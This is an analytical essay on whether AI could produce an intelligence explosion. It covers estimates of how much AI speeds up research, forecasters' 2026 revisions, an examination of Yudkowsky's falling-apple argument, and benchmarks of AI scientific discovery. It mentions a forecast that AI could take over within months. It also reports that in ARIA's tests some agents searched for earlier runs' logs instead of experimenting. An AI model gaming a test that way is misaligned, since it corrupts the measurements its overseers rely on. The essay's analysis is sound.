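Training a frontier model can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software efficiency doubles every two weeks when progress is ten times as fast as today, so it would double more than six times during one three-month run. That seems hard to achieve if each improvement has to wait for a new model.

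Developers can improve an existing model with further training or better tools, and efficiency gains can shorten training runs, as Eth and Davidson argue. But nobody has direct evidence on how much either method can achieve. Training time is probably the least studied of the frictions, and it matters a great deal for the fastest scenarios, which need new model generations much less than three months apart.

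### How much AI already speeds up research

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether current AI systems speed up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, each extra point on the index has taken roughly 15 per cent more computing power or an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency. They also assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, so a 15 per cent gain in efficiency takes about 15 per cent more research effort. The acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

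Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Their rough estimate of the real gain is 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time had not shown that AI tools made engineers faster, and one influential study found that they made them slower. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A 9 per cent gain compounded over 16 points gives a fourfold increase. Meeting the threshold would have required more than a ninefold increase.

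Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would put the average gain below 9 per cent. But the tools improved enormously over the period being averaged, so the gain from the latest systems may be larger. The researchers believe the gain has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The 15 per cent threshold is just as uncertain. In one of the estimates they collect, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would be about 7 per cent, and AI would already be past it. If efficiency at the frontier grew only 2.5-fold, as another estimate suggests, the threshold would be about 18 per cent. The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the acceleration hasn't started, and weaker evidence about how far away it is.

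The companies' own figures have risen much faster than 9 per cent. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent in early 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

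These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. Suppose researchers spend 40 per cent of their time writing code and AI cuts that to nothing. They then finish their work about 1.7 times as fast, even though AI writes all the code. Similarly, in Tadepalli's model, if AI could do 26 per cent of research tasks and gave no help with the rest, unlimited AI labour would little more than double research output. Anthropic's 26 per cent measures something different, and AI does help people with the other work, so this result is only a rough guide.

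| Measure | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own estimates, METR survey, 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as productive | Self-reported |
| Anthropic engineers' own estimates, 2026 | About 4 times as productive | Self-reported, very likely too high |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as many lines | More code is not necessarily more progress |
| Choosing research directions, April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64 per cent of the time | Anthropic tested its own model |

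Cunningham and colleagues collected all four figures. The twofold and eightfold figures differ mostly because they measure different things, and none of the four measures how quickly better AI systems arrive.

AI systems also still fail at some research work. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, could not do some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

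If AI were greatly speeding up AI research, capabilities should be improving faster than before. METR's time horizon fits that prediction. It used to double about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three. But companies have also increased the computing power they use for training four- to fivefold each year, so we can't tell from the trend how much of the improvement came from AI doing research. Chan and colleagues describe progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady, and an intelligence explosion would be a clear break from that pattern.

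### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected the second to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI would produce ideas easily and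 the hard part would be telling the good ones from the bad.

People at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research. Academics more often expected large obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Company researchers have seen the recent progress firsthand, which is a reason to take them seriously. But the companies have investors to impress, and they attract people who already believe in rapid progress. Academics face pressures too, and one PhD student said that raising the subject in academia can make a person look like a crank.

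The sample can't show what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place before most of the increases that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026, so some participants may have changed their minds.

### Late 2026

Several well-known forecasters changed their minds in November 2026, after METR published a report from inside Anthropic. Paul Christiano had argued for a slower takeoff in his debate with Yudkowsky. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

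The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved in the same direction. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had brought its forecasts forward only slightly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the group's November update under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superintelligence that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He also complains that people are treating the report as a revelation when the companies had been publishing similar information for months. If he is right, the new forecasts are partly a late reaction to information that was already public.

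The companies are also more open about the process. *2027: When AI Starts Building Smarter AI*, a post on a personal blog, reports that OpenAI rated its Astra 6.2 model "High" for AI self-improvement in November. It also quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). OpenAI has also published figures on how the perplexity of its models has improved over time, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. These figures are more useful than remarks like Brin's, which don't show how strong the feedback is. If other companies published them too, outsiders could check whether progress was speeding up.

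### Which speeds are plausible

The evidence is compatible with a wide range of speeds. If experiments have to grow with frontier training runs, automation could speed up software progress temporarily, but progress would then slow down until companies built more data centres. If researchers can work around the shortage of chips and r is well above 1, progress could become ten times as fast within a year or two of full automation, and perhaps sooner because of the jump in labour. Very little of the evidence is independent. Whitfill co-wrote both studies of historical data and the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, and Eth and Davidson both co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues.

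How long a takeoff would last also depends on how much progress separates the first fully automated AI researcher from superintelligence, which nobody knows. If, for illustration, that gap were five years of progress at today's pace, AI would close it in six months at ten times that pace. At thirty times, the ceiling in Davidson's example, it would take two months.

None of these studies establishes that a takeoff could happen in hours or days. On the same assumption, covering the distance in a day would require a sustained speed-up of more than 1,800 times, with no waiting for training runs or large experiments. An AI might conceivably manage this by rewriting the software around itself or by finding a much better way to learn while in use. Nobody has shown whether such changes could take a system from human-level research ability to superintelligence. The data give some support to a takeoff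 of months, though that depends on assumptions that could easily be wrong.

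## How much evidence a theory of physics needs

A takeoff lasting a few months would produce a very capable machine, but the machine would still have to know how the physical world works before it could design new technology. Step 2 of the argument is that it could learn this from very little evidence. People who believe this often cite Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, especially its sentence about a webcam and a falling apple.

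### The message in the stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day, stars start becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, one star every 1,005 milliseconds. The changes look evenly spaced only from Earth. Astronomers record them as a string of bits.

People first look for repetition. The first 32 bits differ from the next 32 in only seven places, while two random strings would differ in about sixteen. After four and a half hours, at the 16,385th bit, the message starts to repeat, though not exactly. Since 16,384 is 512 times 32, this suggests a picture with 512 cells in each row and 32 bits for each cell. The stars stop changing after 256 rows. The whole grid has 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, and takes seven weeks to arrive.

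Neighbouring cells in a row are more alike than neighbouring cells in a column, so the grid isn't an ordinary picture. After years of work, two theories remain. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, where three of the dimensions behave differently from the other two. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes step by step according to fixed rules. To guard against theories that fit the data only in hindsight, people show the first 32 rows to bright students who have never seen the rest, and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

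Ten years later the stars start changing again. The second grid fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted, so physicists start writing equations of motion. The third grid, after another ten years, is the first to contain information about acceleration, and the physicists have to revise their equations heavily. The fourth grid adds little, and the fifth, sixth and seventh look much as expected.

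Some of this is realistic. According to Science News' *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math*, the computer scientist Hector Zenil and his colleagues have developed a method that tries arranging a string of bits in every possible number and size of dimensions. A hundred bits, for example, could be a 10-by-10 picture or a 4-by-25 one.

In 2022 a LessWrong user posted *Contest: An Alien Message*, which challenged readers to work out what had produced a file of binary data. Readers found the complete program in two days. It started with three numbers, then repeatedly took numbers from the front of a list, combined them with a simple formula, and added the results to the end. One reader was disappointed by the file's trivial encoding, since the harder question was whether people could decode arbitrary data. The organiser agreed that the puzzle was too easy, partly because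 the file contained everything the program had done. Three frames of a webcam video would have been harder to decode, because they are only a few measurements of a much larger system.

### The claim about the apple

Yudkowsky claims that a Bayesian superintelligence, meaning one that updates its beliefs as probability theory requires, would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third webcam frame of a falling apple. General relativity is Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky says it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but the machine would be directly considering it. He says the machine might guess the theory from the first frame if it could also see a bent blade of grass. He thinks our own civilisation would also come up with it if we had ten years to analyse each frame.

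This is weaker than saying that the machine would know that general relativity is true. The summary that LessWrong reposted as *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* makes an even more modest claim, that one or two frames of a picture would be enough to deduce principles like Galileo's, such as the constant acceleration of falling objects. Even that would normally take at least four frames, because two positions give a speed, a third shows that the speed is changing, and a fourth is needed to show whether the acceleration is constant.

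A person can write down a theory without any evidence for it, but having grounds to believe it takes evidence that favours it over its rivals. Building something with the theory requires more, such as the values of physical constants, the properties of particular materials, and enough computing power to work out the consequences. Yudkowsky's sentence describes something between writing down general relativity and having grounds to believe it, but the claim that humans would lose a confrontation depends on what the machine could build.

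### What one bit can do

Yudkowsky was partly answering people who point out a theoretical limit to how much anyone can deduce from a given amount of data. He agrees that the limit exists, since an additional bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

If fifty of a hundred equally likely theories predict that the next bit will be 1 and the other fifty predict 0, the bit will eliminate fifty theories either way. If only one theory predicts a 1, then a 1 would eliminate the other ninety-nine, but the bit will probably be a 0, which eliminates only one. The average number eliminated in this second case is about two.

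This limit is generous. Ten bits can cut the number of possibilities by a factor of about a thousand, and twenty bits by a factor of about a million, so four million bits could in principle single out one theory from an enormous number of candidates.

Yudkowsky mentions two other limits that matter more for the apple. A repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

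File size is therefore a poor guide to how much anyone can learn from a picture. Centauri Dreams' *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (2021) gives the example of the Apollo 17 photograph of the whole Earth, which takes up 27 megabytes uncompressed and 12.9 megabytes after lossless compression. Accepting some loss of quality reduces it to 1.1 or even 0.4 megabytes. Video usually compresses much further because each frame is nearly the same as the one before.

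### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction to show how much information the data could yield in theory. It is an ideal method of inference, which no computer can carry out exactly, that weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and updates on the data. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in the 1960s, two decades before his model of self-improving computers.

Evidence alone can't decide between theories that fit it equally well. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a watch that shows one o'clock. It may be one o'clock, or three o'clock with the watch two hours slow. Hardly anyone takes the second possibility seriously, because it is less plausible to begin with.

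Solomonoff induction bases this initial plausibility on simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A very short program can print a thousand 9s, but a program that prints a random thousand-digit number has to contain all the digits.

In its simplest form, the method treats every possible program as a hypothesis about what is producing the data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. The method then discards every program whose output conflicts with the data and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the rest. Suppose the data so far are 01010101, a 10-bit program prints 01 forever, and an 18-bit program prints 01 four times and then only zeros. Both programs fit the data, but the shorter one has 256 times as much weight in the vote.

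A theorem that Rathmanner and Hutter present shows why this ideal is so powerful. If the process that actually produces the data has an initial weight of w, the probabilities that the method gives to wrong predictions add up to at most ln(1/w), however long it runs. That is about 0.7K if the shortest program for the process has K bits. Someone who always bet on the bit to which the method gives the higher probability would make at most about 1.4K mistakes, because each mistake adds at least 1/2 to the sum.

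K might be fairly small for the laws of physics. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, roughly estimated K for the Standard Model, which covers all known particles and forces except gravity, together with a theory of gravity. He thought three pages would be enough to state them, including the mathematics they rely on. A program that simulated the universe, very inefficiently, would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits), and the shortest possible program might be a tenth of that (16,000 bits).

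*Seeking Inspiration from the Standard Model in Order to Go Beyond it*, a 1994 physics paper, gives a much smaller figure of at least 200 bits, but this counts only the information that the Standard Model leaves unexplained.

Three uncompressed 1,280-by-720 webcam frames contain about 66 million bits, roughly 400 times Hutter's larger figure, so the number of bits doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's claim.

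But the theorem doesn't support the claim either. It guarantees good predictions, and a machine could predict every future frame of every falling apple without relativity. The guarantee is also about the long run. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the initial weights stop mattering once there is enough data, but can make a big difference before then.

The weights also depend on which universal computer runs the programs or, loosely, on the programming language. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that switching to a different universal computer changes the limit on errors by only a constant. A constant hardly matters over billions of observations, but over three frames it could decide which theory ranks highest. Rathmanner and Hutter would exclude computers with a built-in bias towards particular answers, but they admit that nobody has rigorously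 defined an unbiased one.

### How Einstein found the theory

In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky asks how much evidence it takes just to think of the right theory. Singling out one of 100 million possible hypotheses takes about 27 bits of evidence, because 2^27 is about 134 million. A test that a wrong hypothesis has a one-in-a-million chance of passing provides about 20 bits, which would still leave about a hundred candidates.

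Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein must already have had a lot of evidence for general relativity when he first wrote down its equations, or he couldn't have picked them out from so many alternatives. It would also be a strange coincidence to have just enough evidence to find a theory but not enough to believe it. A journalist once asked Einstein what he would do if the 1919 eclipse observations contradicted his theory, and he replied that he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky thinks this reply was less arrogant than it sounds.

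Some commenters replied that Einstein may have just been lucky. Most theorists who are sure of a new theory turn out to be wrong, and anyone can generate theories by flipping coins. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky accepts that history mostly records the people whose reasoning worked, but he thinks Einstein was right too many times in a row, choosing from too large a space of theories, for luck alone to explain it.

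*Einstein's Speed* also describes where the evidence came from. Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism contain a fixed speed of light. Einstein thought nobody in a closed room should be able to tell how fast the room was moving, and he rebuilt physics so that only relative speeds had any meaning. He then tried to do the same for acceleration. He knew that the mass that makes an object hard to push always equals the mass that gravity acts on. After spending several years learning the mathematics of curved space, he wrote down the simplest theory with the properties he wanted. According to Yudkowsky, he used the known anomaly in Mercury's orbit only to check the result.

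On this account, Einstein inferred one law of physics from the general character of the others. A machine that had seen only three frames of a falling apple would have no other laws to reason from, so Einstein's success is weak evidence that such a machine could infer a law of physics.

Confirming the theory was also hard, even with equipment chosen for the purpose. General relativity predicts that the Sun bends starlight twice as much as Newton's theory predicts. In *The Knowledge Machine*, Strevens describes 18 photographs that one of the eclipse teams took in Brazil in 1919, which together gave an almost perfectly Newtonian result. Other photographs favoured Einstein, but Yudkowsky notes that the measurements were too imprecise to be reliable and that they did so essentially by luck.

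### The apple in numbers

Suppose the webcam records 30 frames a second, the apple starts from rest in the first frame, and each pixel covers one millimetre.

Three frames span a fifteenth of a second. The apple falls about half a centimetre between the first and second frames and 1.6 centimetres between the second and third. The difference between these two distances, about 11 pixels, gives the acceleration. If the machine can locate the apple to within a tenth of a pixel, it can calculate the acceleration to about 2 per cent, but only in terms of pixels and frames, because it cannot convert these units to metres and seconds.

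Near the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's theory by roughly 7 parts in 10 billion. Over 2.2 centimetres, the correction is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, which is less than a third of the radius of a hydrogen atom and about 65 million times smaller than a pixel. A better camera wouldn't reveal the correction, because the machine has to estimate the strength of gravity from the same fall, and that estimate would absorb so small a difference.

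The frames therefore barely change the odds between the two theories, which depend almost entirely on their relative simplicity. If general relativity takes 10 bits more to write down than Newton's theory, it starts out about a thousand times less likely and stays that way. If it takes 100 bits more, it is about 10³⁰ times less likely. If the two are equally long, they are equally likely. Nobody has measured the real difference, so "under direct consideration" could mean that general relativity is a serious rival, or only that it is one of the infinitely many computable theories that Solomonoff induction includes before the first frame arrives.

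Simplicity can be a good guide. Hutter mentions that Copernicus's Sun-centred model at first predicted the planets no better than the Earth-centred one, but it was much simpler, and Kepler's refinements later made it more accurate. But in the case of the apple, some theories are simpler than both Newton's and Einstein's, such as the theory that everything accelerates downwards at the same rate.

### Objections from a physicist

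The blogger and computational physicist titotal criticized the apple passage at length in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). titotal argues against the claim that the machine would think Newton's theory highly likely after three frames, and general relativity fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass. This is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. titotal acknowledges that the passage can be read in other ways, and most of the objections also apply to the weaker claim.

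Many explanations fit the frames as well as Newton's does. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground could pull on everything with a constant force, or objects could have some property like electric charge that draws them downwards. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times farther away than anything in view, so a machine that favours simple theories has little reason to choose it. The frames also can't show that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because the Earth's pull changes by only about 7 parts in a billion over a fall of 2.2 centimetres.

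The spaceship is an interesting case because general relativity starts from the idea that nobody in a closed room can tell gravity from acceleration. But this idea was a useful clue for Einstein only because he already knew a good deal about both.

Another objection is that scientists have to isolate what they want to measure. In Newton's theory, two apples attract each other, but titotal calculates that the effect is far too small for a webcam to detect. The calculation seems to contain a mistake. The force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. The critique gives 2 × 10⁻¹² and uses the same number for the acceleration, apparently without dividing by the mass of 0.1 kilograms. The correct acceleration is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. Each apple would move 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, not a tenth of a nanometre as the critique has it,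 and in empty space the apples would collide after about 30 hours, not five days.

The conclusion still holds by a wide margin. A movement of 1.3 nanometres is about a millionth of a pixel, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times more force than the one causing that movement. To measure the gravitational attraction between two objects, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. Ordinary video footage would not include such a setup.

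According to titotal, two apples falling side by side would even seem to count against Newton's theory, because they don't visibly move towards each other. That is true, but a heavy apple and a light one would also fall at the same rate. Einstein built his theory partly on that fact, so the video would contain a little evidence for it.

Extra frames soon become redundant. The first picture rules out an enormous number of possible worlds, the second may show that the apple is a solid object turning in three dimensions, and the third shows acceleration. After twenty frames of steady acceleration, the twenty-first adds very little. Likewise, in Yudkowsky's story, the physicists learn almost nothing from the last three grids. More pixels don't necessarily help either. In a dark room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera records hardly any more than a Game Boy camera.

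The blade of grass has similar problems. How far it bends depends on its weight, its density and the structure of its cells, none of which the machine knows. The critique also shows pictures of an apple and some grass that turn out to be computer graphics, made by software that used neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A machine that had seen only its own pictures could not rule out that they came from a simulation with much simpler rules than real physics.

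### Replies to the objections

Commenters on LessWrong defended parts of Yudkowsky's claim. One guessed that general relativity or quantum field theory would fit into less than a kilobyte, while a few pictures contain megabytes. That guess is lower than Hutter's estimate for a full simulation, but an equation takes less space to write down than a program that solves it.

Another commenter pointed out that a theory can be simple to state but take a lot of computation to apply. A programmer simulating a falling apple in a video game would use constant acceleration because it takes little computation, but Solomonoff induction judges simplicity by program length alone. To a mind as comfortable with curved geometry as people are with flat geometry, general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory. However, the same commenter declined to defend the claim about three frames, and agreed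 that general relativity is a much more natural idea for someone who already has strong evidence for special relativity.

Other replies concerned the detail in real photographs. Shadows show where the light comes from, and water drops on an apple bend the light passing through them. A machine that worked out enough about light might get to electromagnetism, and then to relativity. Physicists took roughly this route, but they had much better data. A webcam reduces the whole spectrum to three numbers for each pixel, which hides the fine lines that reveal which atoms are present, and noise obscures many of the fainter effects. Studying light is still more promising than studying the apple's fall, which contains almost no information about relativity.

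The machine could also reason that somebody must have built the camera. Most conceivable laws of physics probably don't allow chemistry, life or engineers, and a purely Newtonian world might not allow apples. An ideal reasoner could use this to eliminate many theories, but working out which laws produce living things would take an enormous calculation. The result would probably favour quantum physics more directly than general relativity.

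Another commenter noticed a weakness in the argument from short programs. A law of gravity doesn't predict any pixels until someone adds that there is a camera, where it is pointing, and that it is on a planet with apples. These linking rules could easily take more bits than the laws of physics. Since Solomonoff induction penalises all bits equally, it might rank a more complicated law, such as one about coloured patches moving across a flat grid, higher if that law made the picture easier to produce. A defender of the claim thought a megabyte of linking rules, about a third of one uncompressed webcam frame, might be enough.

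Hutter's measure of a theory accounts for this by adding the length of the program for the universe to the length of the program that extracts what an observer sees. He thinks specifying the observer's location takes few bits: about 75 to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 to pick out the Earth from the planets, and 33 to pick out one person from seven billion, for a total of 111. But that calculation leaves out random events and the observer's powers of perception. If chance played a part in whether this apple exists and what it looks like, the measure must also include the bits that specify those details, and there could be far more than 111 of them.

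The replies show that the amount of raw data is not the obstacle and that titotal is too quick to treat Newton's theory as the obvious default, but they don't establish that three frames would give much reason to take general relativity seriously.

### Limited computers and a large library

Everything so far concerns an ideal reasoner using Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out. No general method can find the shortest program that produces a given string. Even a limited search would be hopeless, since there are more than 10³⁰⁰ possible 1,000-bit programs, and Hutter's lowest guess for the laws of physics is sixteen times that length. Solomonoff thought the ideal could still serve as a "gold standard" for judging practical methods. A real AI would have to find theories by analogy, mathematics and trial and error, as people do, though perhaps much faster and better.

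Yudkowsky would bet, though not at very extreme odds, that nobody, including a superintelligence, will ever come remotely close to using sensory information with full efficiency. A superintelligence could still use its evidence vastly better than people do, but the ideal of full efficiency can't establish how much better.

A real AI would also start with far more than three frames. It would have textbooks, papers and the results of centuries of experiments. This weakens Yudkowsky's example, because the AI wouldn't need to discover general relativity, and explaining it would only show that the AI had read about it. It also weakens titotal's objections, because the scientific record contains Cavendish's measurements, the orbit of Mercury and the spectra of the stars, and other people have already isolated many of the variables. As titotal acknowledges, no real AI would be anywhere near as constrained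 as the one in the example.

Step 2 therefore depends more on how much undiscovered knowledge the existing record already implies. Einstein's work suggests it could be a lot. *Einstein's Speed* imagines an alternative history in which physicists spend decades adding corrections to Newton's theory, then insist that nobody could have found the final equations without the extra experiments. Today's evidence may also imply theories that nobody has found, and an AI that found them could make rapid progress without a new laboratory.

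It could not do this where the record lacks the relevant measurements. If two theories are about equally simple and predict the same results for every experiment done so far, choosing between them requires a new experiment.

A correct theory is also not enough to build things. Physicists already have quantum electrodynamics, which Hutter describes as the theory of all chemical processes, but he also calls it a nightmare to compute. This is partly why chemists still run experiments. Better algorithms could reduce the need for experiments, but the webcam example doesn't show by how much. Even in Yudkowsky's story, the humans read the aliens' physics papers before they build anything in the aliens' world.

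## Tests of AI systems on discovering unknown laws

Researchers can test how well existing AI systems discover laws that nobody taught them. Most of these systems are language models, which learn by predicting text that includes most of published physics, so a model that states Newton's law of gravity has probably just remembered it. To rule out memory, researchers have invented worlds with unfamiliar laws or trained models only on text from before a discovery.

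### Five invented worlds

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds research, describes five such worlds in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). They imitate chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference (working out what causes what). Each has about five hidden rules that make experiments turn out quite differently than they would on Earth. ARIA keeps the rules secret so they don't end up in future models' training data.

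Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha of ARIA built a system called Albert to explore these worlds, according to ARIA's summary, *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026). Albert consists of several AI agents. An "Explorer" takes initial measurements. A "Theorist" reads the results and proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with experiments to test them. A "Director" chooses one, a "Technician" carries out the experiment on simulated instruments, and the results go back to the Theorist. When the records get too long, a "Chronicler" condenses them. The loop runs until the Director judges that the theory is complete, or for 24 hours at most.

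Albert found all five chemistry rules with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but only two with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the causal world, it found every relationship with Gemini and all but one with GPT-5.5. With either model, it found at most three of the five rules in each of the ecology, genetics and physics worlds, and no model that ARIA tried found certain rules in those worlds. Scores had risen significantly over the previous six months.

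These results are evidence that language models can do more than repeat laws they have read about. The strength of that evidence depends on how strange the rules are, which outsiders can't check while the rules are secret. ARIA also worries that worlds created with the help of AI models may happen to suit AI models.

The scoring was generous too. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. A hypothetical model that found all five rules in 40 per cent of its runs would get full marks 78 per cent of the time. Wrong rules carried no penalty, so a theory with five correct rules and twenty false ones would score as well as one with only the five correct rules. Anyone using the longer theory to build something would have to work out which rules to trust. Partly correct rules, however, earned nothing.

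The main limitation for step 2 of the argument, the claim that a superintelligence needs little evidence, is that the score doesn't depend on how many experiments Albert ran. A system that found a rule after five experiments would score no higher than one that needed five hundred. Experiments did count against Albert in a separate ARIA test, in which it had to mix 40 base compounds into the best possible material. Letting Albert write its own programs, or keep notes on good strategies between runs, helped surprisingly little. But that test rewards finding a good mixture, which a system can do without understanding why the mixture is good.

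In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments. ARIA then isolated the runs from each other, because reading old logs spoils a test of discovery. Reading earlier results is still a sensible way to learn about the world, and a superintelligence would presumably read the scientific record too.

### Models trained on old books

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the question from a report on one of the models that people have since trained on old text. The test would be useful because historians know roughly what evidence Einstein had. If a model worked out the theory from the same evidence, that would support the idea that today's scientific record also implies theories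 nobody has noticed.

Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He then trained it on additional physics texts and used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning about experiments that nineteenth-century physics can't explain. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, his description of one version, gives the examples of the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the radiation from hot objects, and radioactive decay. That version scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, and a later version scored higher. Hla also trained *GPT-1905* on about 40 billion tokens of text that stops just before special relativity but includes Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons.

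An AI system with a perfect score on these contradictions would still have done much less than Einstein did. Someone who knows modern physics picked the experiments for it, but in 1900 a large part of the problem was seeing which of many puzzling results mattered. Explaining why an old theory fails is also easier than finding the new one.

The models are also weak. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues compared several in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces their own model, TypewriterLM. One test was ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Most have four possible answers, so guessing gets about 25 per cent.

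| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | ARC-Challenge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

The questions use modern language, which puts the historical models at a slight disadvantage in this comparison. But a model that does no better than guessing on school science will not discover general relativity, and its failure would be almost no evidence of what a stronger model could do with the same books.

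A stronger model would need more text, but text from before these cutoffs is limited. Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens from before 1914, and Talkie's developers used 260 billion from before 1931, while modern language models train on trillions. In *Introducing talkie*, the developers say they are training a larger model at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Such a model would still be far behind the systems of 2026.

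Later knowledge also leaks into these models. Talkie's training text is supposed to end in 1930, but Luo and colleagues note that the model correctly names the American president of 1936. Hla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* uses a separate base model because the standard GPT-1900 was trained on some text from after 1900. Scanned books contain later library stamps, catalogue entries and editors' notes. Developers can also introduce modern knowledge when they teach a model to answer questions, because the example answers usually come from living people or current AI systems. Luo and colleagues avoided this by allowing only answers whose words came from an old source passage or a short list of common function words.

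Even a small leak could spoil a test of whether an AI system can discover relativity, because most of the difficulty lies in picking the right idea out of an enormous number of possibilities. One sentence about curved space in a preface added later to an older book might give that idea away.

Another approach is to disguise a known discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turned landmark ideas into puzzles without the usual technical terms and asked models to reconstruct the solutions. This test can be used on the strongest models, but they might recognise the idea despite the new wording.

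### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits, and Newton later found a law that explained them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learned to predict orbits would also learn the law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, which is small by current standards, on ten million sequences of simulated orbits, or 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for solar systems outside its training data were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

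The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. In Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and on the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the best match was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, which doesn't include the distance or the other mass. Five samples produced five different formulas, all of them nonsense. The search found the correct law every time when it was used on a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was possible.

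The orbits contained plenty of evidence for Newton's law, but the model failed to use it because it could predict the next position well without the law. If that is typical, how much a system learns from its data depends heavily on how it learns, and having a lot of data doesn't guarantee that it will find the underlying theory.

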